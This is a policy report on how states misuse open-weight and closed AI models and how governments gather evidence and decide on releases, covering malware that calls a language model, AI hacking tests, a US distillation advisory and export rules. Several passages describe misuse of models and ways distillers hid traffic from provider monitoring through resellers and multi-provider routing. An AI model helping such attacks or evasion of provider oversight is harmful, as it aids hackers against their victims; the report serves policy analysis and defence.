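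Tests can underestimate a model, too. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process, so a patient attacker with a bigger budget might get further. A skilled hacker working with the model might also succeed at tasks it fails alone.

Observed cases can correct some of these errors. Before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG, researchers at MITRE had built a nearly identical program in the lab for a project measuring how well models help with attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* quotes one of them, Gianpaolo Russo, who called the Russian version "fairly primitive" because people had scripted all the control and the model handled only small tasks. The researchers had correctly expected hackers to build a model into malware, but the hackers gave it much less independence than a test of autonomous hacking would assume.

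A capability test matched observed use more closely in the autumn of 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The next month, Google announced that it had found exploit_agent, a system that also worked backwards from security fixes. Someone was already attempting the kind of attack that Epoch had tested, though nothing shows that an open-weight model did the work, since the system's server was also connected to commercial models.

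Such checks can show that a test score was too low more easily than they can confirm it. If incident responders found Kimi K3 using a flaw in Chrome to run arbitrary code, officials would know that its score of zero out of 41 understated its ability. If they found nothing, it might be because the model can't do it, because nobody has tried or because nobody noticed. Responders could make the comparison more precise by recording which model the intruders used, how far it got without help and what stopped it. Testers could then check whether a model fails at the same steps in a real network as in a simulation.

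## What intelligence agencies collect and what they have concluded

Finding out whether a foreign hacking unit is running a downloaded model, and what for, usually requires access to the unit's people, communications or computers. Intelligence agencies are the only organisations that routinely try to get that access. They publish little of what they find, and their public judgements on AI are mostly less specific than the case reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

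### What agencies can collect

A model on an isolated network sends nothing over the internet, so agencies that intercept communications may have no traffic to collect from it. But the people running it still have to order processors, ask contractors for help with software faults and send results to other offices, and agencies can intercept those messages. If hackers connect to the model from a different building, interception may show that they are using a server, but encryption will usually hide their prompts.

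A human source can explain things that logs don't record. An engineer in the unit might know why it chose Qwen over a commercial service, whether the staff rely on it, and whether they turned to it after a company banned their accounts. Analysts need this information to measure displacement and uplift, and can hardly get it any other way. But the engineer may know nothing about other offices, and a paid source has a reason to make the work sound important.

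Analysts can identify which model the owner of a seized computer used by comparing the weights on the disk with the published files. An unmodified copy will match exactly, and a retrained one will usually have the same structure as the original. Common programs for running models also save past conversations on the machine. Soldiers and police sometimes capture computers from contractors or on a battlefield, but rarely from an intelligence service's headquarters.

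Agencies can see most if they break into the adversary's own network, where they may be able to read prompts and replies as they appear. An American indictment from July 2018 suggests how detailed such a view can be. Prosecutors charged 12 officers of Russia's GRU over hacking during the 2016 election. They listed phrases that they said GRU officers had searched for from a Moscow server during one 37-minute period, and that appeared later that day in a blog post by Guccifer 2.0, the officers' online persona. Prosecutors did not explain there how investigators knew about the searches, so they may not have got the information by hacking. An agency with a similar view today could list a unit's prompts and see how many of the answers were useful.

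Even an agency with excellent access sees only some of the units that matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 hacking units, five of which run their own models, and that a foreign agency has access to three of the 20. If those three are a random selection, there is a 40% chance that none of them runs its own model. In practice, agencies get into careless units more easily, so the selection is not random.

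Analysts also have to be looking for evidence of model use. An agency that spent years getting into a missile institute's network will want to know about the missiles, and may not record which language model the engineers use to write their reports. Governments that want this information would have to ask their agencies for it, and accept that collecting it takes time away from other work.

### How company evidence reaches American agencies

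An AI company that discovers state hackers can volunteer what it knows, as Anthropic did when it told government authorities about the platform that served virologists. But American law makes some evidence harder to share. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily handing them to the government. Exceptions include emergencies that threaten someone's life and disclosures that protect the company's own rights or property. Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, but it probably covers them.

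The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies more freedom in hacking cases by letting them share "cyber threat indicators" with the government and each other despite other laws. It also shields them from lawsuits if they follow its rules. These indicators include signs of malicious scanning, software flaws and ways of defeating security controls. Before sharing them, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat. Anthropic could therefore use the Act to share the addresses of GTG-20006's servers. A propaganda office's draft posts, or an engineer's questions about guiding a rocket, would not obviously qualify. Most influence, repression and weapons work falls outside the Act, although company reports describe many cases of all three.

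The 2015 Act is also temporary. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026. A later extension ran to 30 September 2026, and protection after that date depends on another renewal. When the Act lapses, companies can still share evidence, but their lawyers have to fit each disclosure into the older exceptions. This takes longer and may lead companies to share less.

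Agencies can also compel disclosure. They can use subpoenas and warrants, as police do, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government require American providers to hand over the communications of particular foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures but not each target. Congress must periodically renew Section 702, and in April 2024 it did so for only two years.

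Section 702 is of limited use for finding unknown hackers, because an agency has to name something to search for, such as an email address, and must reasonably believe that the person using it is a foreigner outside the United States. A Chinese operator who uses a stolen American account through a server in Virginia looks like an American customer. Before the agency can target the account, somebody, usually the AI company, has to work out that the user is a foreigner abroad.

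Privacy rules matter partly because the logs of a hacking case can contain victims' information as well as the hackers'. GTG-20006, for example, gave Claude thousands of stolen documents to sort. Agencies must follow rules on how long they keep information about Americans and who may see it. They also cannot obtain records that do not exist, so a court order may produce little more than billing details if the customer has a zero data retention agreement.

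Secrecy limits what agencies can tell companies in return. An agency might learn from a human source that a foreign unit is using a particular chatbot account. If it warns the company and the company bans the account, the unit may start looking for the source. The agency might prefer to leave the account open and watch it, but the company, unaware of this, might ban it anyway. AI company staff with security clearances can reduce the problem, but they may not be free to tell colleagues why an account should stay open.

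No established centre pools this information across the industry. The AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, and in June 2026 *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, still urged the government to set one up. Three months later, American security agencies called for AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to share intelligence with one another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies did not say who would convene these companies or what legal protection the companies would have.

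### The plan to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who buy through foreign resellers. The proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports came from President Biden's order of October 2023.

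The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which had been the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could return to the identity checks without a new order.

Training reports would have revealed almost nothing about people who run downloaded models, because running a model takes so much less computing than training one. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. The Qwen model that APT28's LAMEHUG malware used has 32 billion parameters, so each token takes about 64 billion operations:

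Tokens needed to reach the threshold = 10^26 / (6.4 × 10^10) ≈ 1.6 × 10^15

A hacking unit that generated a billion tokens a day would take over 4,000 years to reach the reporting threshold. Retraining the model on the unit's own attack code would not trigger a report either. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run on 100 million tokens would need about 2 × 10^19 operations, or about one five-millionth of the threshold.

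Identity checks would have helped a little more. A foreign service renting processors from an American cloud company would have had to produce a convincing false identity, which investigators could have followed up later. But the checks would not have shown what the renter was using the processors for. They would also have missed the hackers in the UNC6508 case, who used genuine customers' accounts, and any foreign service that owned its hardware.

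### Which agencies do what

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks. In September 2023 it announced its AI Security Center, which works with industry to help protect AI systems. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 also directed the centre to develop classified tests of whether models could help with hacking. The memorandum called for a review of intelligence priorities to improve how agencies identify foreign intelligence threats to the American AI industry. Those threats were mainly espionage against AI companies, so a foreign service that quietly ran a legally downloaded model would not have been an obvious target.

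Trump issued his own memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as guidance for speeding up the use of AI in national security. The memorandum directs the NSA's AI Security Center and other bodies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include information sharing and joint testing. The Congressional Research Service does not say whether NSPM-11 formally replaced Biden's memorandum, but the centre survived the change of president.

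Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary access to new models before release. The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, working with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and willing companies. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real and decide which fixes come first. It was due by 2 July and the benchmark by 1 August. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, and that a central store of sensitive information about models and threats would itself attract hackers.

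The order's text does not set up a programme for tracking foreign misuse of open or closed models. The nearest provision directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutions can produce good evidence, as the GRU indictment did, but they follow individual crimes and seldom reach a foreign state's officers. The clearinghouse will gather information about flaws and the benchmark will provide information about models, so neither has to show who is using a model against whom.

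By June 2026, according to Remler, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. Remler wanted future assessments within 72 hours, along with a classified testing programme at the Energy Department and monthly meetings with allies. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3 more quickly the following month, but even fast tests don't show how a model is actually used, so intelligence agencies still have to find that out.

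Britain divides the work in a similar way. The AI Security Institute tests models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assesses threats. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that can intercept communications and hack foreign computers under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 if a minister issues a warrant and a senior judge approves it. NCSC analysts can therefore combine secret intelligence with what companies and researchers tell them. American companies run most of the leading closed models, so Britain depends on them or on the US government for many of the records it might want.

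### The American threat assessment

Every year, American intelligence agencies publish a joint assessment of the main threats to the country. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) in March, based on information available up to March 14. In a section of about a page on AI, the agencies wrote that it could help with weapons design and hacking and had already influenced targeting in recent wars. They called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it aims to overtake the United States by 2030.

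The assessment does not distinguish between open and closed models, and it gives no example of a foreign government misusing either. The section on hacking describes the threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without mentioning AI. The agencies could have used CERT-UA's report on the LAMEHUG attacks, which came out eight months earlier, and Anthropic's November description of the Chinese group GTG-1002.

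Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to show how likely they think something is, but the AI section contains none of these. The claim that AI "has the potential" to influence hacking would be true at almost any level of threat, so an official could not use it to argue for or against restricting open weights.

When Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to Congress, she gave one example of AI misuse in hacking. Her prepared Senate text, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), describes an August 2025 extortion campaign against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. These targets closely match those in a criminal case that Anthropic published the same month. If it is the same case, her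 only example came from a company's records of a closed model.

Reports of the hearing made the example sound more significant. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called the campaign "China-run", but the prepared Senate text attributes it only to "cyber actors". Gabbard's statement to the House the next day, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), does the same in almost identical words.

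Earlier assessments covered particular kinds of state misuse in more detail. In 2024, according to Defense One, the agencies expected governments to use generative AI to repress critics abroad. In 2025, they judged that China's military probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The 2026 assessment leaves out AI's role in disinformation. Defense One reported this omission alongside the Trump administration's dismantling of earlier efforts to counter false information. Chinese and Russian operations had not stopped, so officials should not treat changes from one year's assessment to the next as changes in the threat.

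The public version may also differ greatly from what the agencies know. Its foreword offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, and agencies have good reason not to reveal that they can see inside a foreign unit's network. But outsiders cannot infer from thin public evidence that secret evidence exists. The published assessment was hardly more specific than an FBI briefing three years earlier, in 2023. In that briefing, an official warned about adversaries' use of AI but gave no specific examples of malicious use, and said that the bureau had not yet brought an AI-related case to court, according to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*.

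### Britain's forecast to 2027

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, is more useful to officials because it makes definite predictions. It covers only hacking, not influence operations. The NCSC uses a standard British government scale that assigns a probability range to each term for likelihood, shown here beside five of the NCSC's judgements.

| Judgement | NCSC's wording | Probability |
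|---|---|---|
| Hackers already use AI to scout targets, find flaws, deceive people, write basic malware and sort stolen data | Almost certainly | 95% or more |
| AI tools will give more states and other groups the ability to break into networks | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| The release of capable open-source models makes it easier to build similar models and specialised tools | Likely | 55–75% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences do not improve | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
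| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |

Unlike the American assessment, the NCSC's forecast specifically covers open models. The NCSC thought their release probably made it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. It expected that only the most capable states, which have the necessary money, data and experts, would get the full benefit of AI in advanced hacking, and that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. But it did not estimate how much easier open models make an attack than closed ones do, and a decision about release depends on that difference.

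The forecast describes no actual cases. The NCSC says its assessments combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, but readers cannot tell which of these supports the judgement about open models. That judgement might rest on intercepted conversations between hackers or on a sensible guess about what free software makes possible. The NCSC gives it a likelihood but no level of confidence.

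Google's discovery of exploit_agent in November 2026 and the success of two OpenAI models on the Zero Energy test network cast doubt on the last judgement in the table. The NCSC could fairly reply that exploit_agent's attacks on known flaws are not advanced and that nobody was defending Zero Energy. It had also warned that technical surprise was likely. Even so, officials should not base a release decision in late 2026 on an estimate from May 2025.

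The NCSC and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have since issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, urging organisations to act on what they call a rapidly changing risk. The statement is addressed to organisations' leaders, whereas the 2025 forecast was also meant to inform government policy.

### The distillation advisory

The most detailed public accusation from American agencies concerns distillation. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A Reuters story carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes an example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train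 a version of Qwen. Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, to make smaller models that cost less to run.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and listed the models each company had targeted. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18 models.

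Distillation by a company affects how long a capability stays exclusive to closed models, though it is not in itself state misuse. The agencies said that Moonshot had used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users only weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. If the allegation is right, some of the closed model's capabilities reached an open-weight model within weeks, though Fable 5's answers probably contributed only to the last stages of training. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April memorandum that distillation lets developers strip security protections from the resulting models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

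The companies' methods also show how a state could hide its use of a closed model. The agencies described "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that get around geographic restrictions and make customers hard to trace. Requests went through several providers at once "to avoid single-point detection", according to the advisory quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that if a provider blocked one route, the traffic moved automatically to another.

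Such traffic is hard to spot partly because the pattern appears only when someone connects the accounts. In February, Anthropic published figures, cited by Lawfare, showing 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Chinese developers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach.

The agencies suggested that providers quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, for instance by making the reasoning shallower. Unlike a ban, this might keep the user on the service, where investigators can keep watching them. But it will harm some innocent customers, since a company running a large benchmark can look much like a distiller. Because the agencies published the advice, distillers know to test the quality of the answers they get.

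The evidence for the Chinese government's role in the campaigns is weak. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld noted that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop went further than the quoted wording and reported that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. Reuters found documents in which Beijing promotes distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. This gives the claim of encouragement some support, though promoting a common technique is different from approving fake accounts.

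Outsiders also cannot check most of the allegations against the Chinese companies. The agencies named models and gave approximate dates, but their main published sources seem to have been DeepSeek's own technical report and the disclosures of American AI companies. Some details, such as MiniMax redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, could have come from a provider's logs. Others, such as how the Chinese companies chose the cheapest route for each request, might have come from spying or a company insider. Readers cannot tell how much the agencies added to what the American companies already knew.

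China rejected the accusations the next day. The Commerce Ministry called them baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It said American developers' own reports showed that they had distilled Chinese models extensively, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

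The ministry's point about common practice has some merit, and the American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. But it is not a defence against the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts and disguised their traffic. Chinese officials had been slightly more open in private. Reuters reported that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were willing to act where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

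The agencies also said that distillation improves Chinese models and so strengthens military and hacking capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted this passage and complained that the agencies gave no evidence for their security accusations. Chinese military purchasing notices that name DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax support part of this claim. They show that the military wants these models, but not that distillation gave the models a skill the military needed.

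The accounts in SecureWorld, CyberScoop and The Next Web do not report that the agencies treat publishing weights as a separate danger. The agencies also have not published an estimate of how much of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from American models. Stricter account checks at Anthropic and OpenAI could give policymakers more time if most of it did, but would make little difference if Moonshot could have reached the same level by itself within a month or two.

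## Using the evidence to decide on model release

Few people in the debate about open weights deny that they carry some risk. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay defending open weights, observes that people disagree about when that risk justifies restricting a release and whether restrictions would make anyone safer. Two officials can accept the same facts about state misuse and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about what to do when the facts don't settle the question.

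### Free release until monitoring shows added harm

In 2024, NTIA advised letting developers keep publishing weights while the government watched for added risk. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* criticizes people who want to restrict Chinese open models for citing national security threats "with little to no supporting evidence". Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty currently makes them a greater danger than the models.

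The benefits these writers want to protect are easy to observe. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports the Business Software Alliance's view that open weights lower the cost of AI across many industries. In *Open vs. closed* (2026), a vice president of the French developer Mistral told CNN that financial companies can use open models to build cyber defences suited to their own needs. A restriction would immediately remove some of these benefits to prevent harm that nobody has measured.

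But if monitoring detected only about 2% of cases, as in the earlier invented example, the record would contain very few cases whether misuse of self-hosted models was rare or common. The evidence also comes late. Reuters reported on ChatBIT, for example, 16 months after Meta released Llama 2.

Supporters of free release can reply that late evidence about one model can still guide officials' decision about the next. This works if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Officials cannot count on that, because Moonshot's open models went from 58% to 95% on one hacking test in about three months. Free release is easiest to defend for a model that adds little to what people can already download.

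### Acting before anyone observes harm

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that existing rules are not equipped for two problems: nobody can recall published weights, and users can get around a model's built-in safeguards. The three researchers, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, don't want a ban. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they argue that technical safeguards, better-prepared societies and new standards could make open models safer. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in a passage that CSET quotes, went further and argued that for some very capable future models the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits.

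Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He has also said that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

The case for caution is that a government can end a delay but can't undo a release. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how well the government uses the time:

Benefit of delay = chance the model is dangerous × chance that tests reveal it × harm avoided

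Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and that delaying its release for tests causes a loss of 15 units. If the tests have a 50% chance of revealing the danger, the delay prevents an expected 25 units of harm, so officials should wait. If the chance is only 20%, the delay prevents an expected 10 units, less than the loss it causes, so they should allow the release. Delay also prevents less harm if another developer is about to publish an equally dangerous model.

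The formula also shows why irreversibility alone is a weak reason to withhold a model. Every release is irreversible, including harmless ones, so without a test for which models are dangerous, the argument would justify withholding all of them. Restrictions can have lasting effects too. If businesses build products on foreign models while restrictions are in place, switching back may take months.

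### Strengthening defences

Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, doubts that controlling models can stop skilled users at all. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he argues that the safeguards on hosted models are only modestly effective and that open models are already powerful enough for many kinds of misuse. He concludes that governments should concentrate on limiting the damage. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues for keeping both open and closed models available so that defensive tools spread widely.

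This argument applies better to state hackers than to amateurs, since states have the skills and equipment to run open models. It also avoids most of the problems of monitoring. A patched server resists an attack whether the attacker used Claude, Qwen or no model, so its owner does not need to know which.

Defences take time to build, however, and Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time. The exploit_agent system, for example, attacked sites that had not yet installed a published fix. Defensive work helps a lot against hacking, partly against influence operations and hardly at all against repression, where some victims have no way to defend themselves. A Malian whose government taps the national phone networks cannot patch those networks, and better email filters will not help a Chinese petitioner whose name is on a police list.

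Delaying a release can help defenders as well. If a developer gives software companies early access to a model that finds security flaws, the companies can fix some of those flaws before hackers can download the model.

### When foreign models are just as good

An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that American export restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing increasingly capable models, and that models are far harder to contain than physical goods. The supply of these models does not depend on one or two companies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, now publishes the weights of some of its best ones. Hedlin (2026) concludes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or lose the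 field to China.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China reported that an American developer had found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months before that finding. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking, although a five-month gap is within the range of four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute had already estimated.

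Once Zhipu had published that model, withholding an American one of the same ability would have denied foreign hackers very little. But in April no open model came close to Mythos Preview, so publishing its weights then would have given every hacking service in the world that level of ability several months earlier. Officials therefore have to compare each model with the open models available at the time, separately for each dangerous skill.

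Remler objects to basing policy on how American and Chinese models compare, because it encourages complacency when America's lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. A model that can run a hacking campaign is dangerous even if a better one exists, which is a good reason to assess Chinese models in absolute terms when planning defences. But officials deciding whether to publish another model still need to know what it would add to those already available.

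### The export rule of January 2025

In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of closed models less capable than the best open model.

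The second exemption nearly made marginal risk a legal test. Keeping a closed model from foreign buyers would achieve little if they could download a better one, so the capability threshold for requiring a licence would have risen as open models improved. The department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. It based its case for controlling closed weights mainly on what adversaries might do with advanced models, such as developing weapons and hacking, rather than on a count of past misuse.

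No open model was near the computing threshold in any case. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. The post argues that open models had already overtaken the capabilities regulators were trying to restrict, citing this model's score of 87.3% on a broad knowledge test, against 86.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 well below the threshold too. Beating GPT-4 Turbo is therefore little evidence that open models had overtaken the models the rule was meant to cover.

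The post is more convincing when it calls the arrangement paradoxical, because a company needed a licence to send certain weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class access to American technology, and neither reason concerned states' misuse of models.

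### American policy since the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 left decisions about release to developers. It told the government to create a supportive environment for open models because start-ups and researchers can use them freely, and because American models might become global standards. The plan also called for tests of dangerous capabilities, but did not name a result that would end the government's support for open weights.

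That support came under pressure in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Lawfare reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were possible. According to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. These complaints concern how Moonshot built its model and would apply even if no foreign government ever misused it.

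Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, signed by more than 230 companies and organisations, defends open weights. It accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern but calls for the government to address it through targeted legal and commercial measures. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the two companies agree at least in opposing such bans.

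Companies on both sides of this dispute had commercial interests. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the major companies behind the letter had a business interest in open models. It also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, whose low prices threatened their own. OpenAI had also signed the letter.

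On 4 August, the White House told AI companies that the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 would not cover open-weight models. Evidence of capability had helped prompt these reviews. The administration sped up its work on them after Anthropic warned in April how good its Mythos model was at finding software flaws. The exemption seems to have had other causes. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

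A voluntary American programme could not have made Moonshot submit its models anyway, and the government can test a Chinese model once the weights are public. But the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds for American open models, because it removes the review from the only releases the developer cannot reverse.

Officials also considered other measures for Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists an order that would have made American companies accept liability for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models, and use of the Entity List, which restricts American business with named foreign organisations. By December neither had become general policy towards Chinese open models, but the government had barred DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in October. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)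 describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The November report by the House committees made 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and bans on those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The committees cited a case of misuse in which someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

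That attack is a reason to take open models seriously, but it does little to support the bans. Keeping DeepSeek off an American agency's computers would not stop a hacker from using it against a bank in Seoul. The bans make more sense as protection against dependence on China or hidden flaws in its models. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, the security columnist Uren (2026) found the report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks of using Chinese models, but was more persuaded by the economic argument that American companies will keep choosing them until they have a good domestic alternative.

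### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act is the main law in force that covers powerful open models directly. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the withdrawn American rule, and the largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with nearly four times the EU threshold. Developers of models above it must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026.

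Reports of state misuse did not determine that threshold, and the Act may not produce many such reports. A developer may never hear about an incident on a foreign agency's computer, and a quiet theft of email might not meet the legal definition of a serious incident. On the commercial side, Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models to escape dependence on American closed ones will replace one dependence with another.

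China has supported open release while keeping the option to limit it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observed that people had predicted a clampdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases continued. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on the core technology of its most advanced models, including their weights. The controls would cover any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

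ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the limit on parameters matters more than the limit on computing. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of 10^26 operations, while four models already had two trillion parameters. The draft rules would exempt weights that are already public, so developers have a reason to publish before the rules become final.

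China's Commerce Ministry gave misuse as a reason for the draft AI export controls. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the ministry's concern about attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems by "non-state actors or malicious entities". But the ministry also promised easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source models, which it could not recall once released. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), foreigners would also keep their access to Chinese models through websites and APIs.

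| Policy | Treatment of open weights | What triggers it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | Exempt | More than 10^26 operations | Withdrawn |
| US pre-release reviews | Exempt for now | A classified hacking benchmark | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Covered | More than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | In force |
| China's draft export controls | New releases may need a licence, perhaps an automatic one | Computing, parameters or global ranking | Draft, with comments closed on 15 November |

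These policies use triggers based on computing power, size, rank or test results, which officials can measure without having to detect misuse. None has a trigger based on how often states misuse models.

### One release decision worked through

Suppose an American developer tells the government that in 60 days it will publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as a closed model that foreign states are known to misuse. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would destroy open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks, and recommends judging open models one at a time instead. To judge this model, officials would need to combine several kinds of evidence.

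The provider of a closed model could tell policymakers what state users did with the model. Its records might show hackers rebuilding malware that had been detected, searching stolen mailboxes and writing attack code for known flaws. The records would also show which requests the model refused and what the hackers did next. They would not show what share of all state hackers used the model, but they would give testers a realistic list of tasks.

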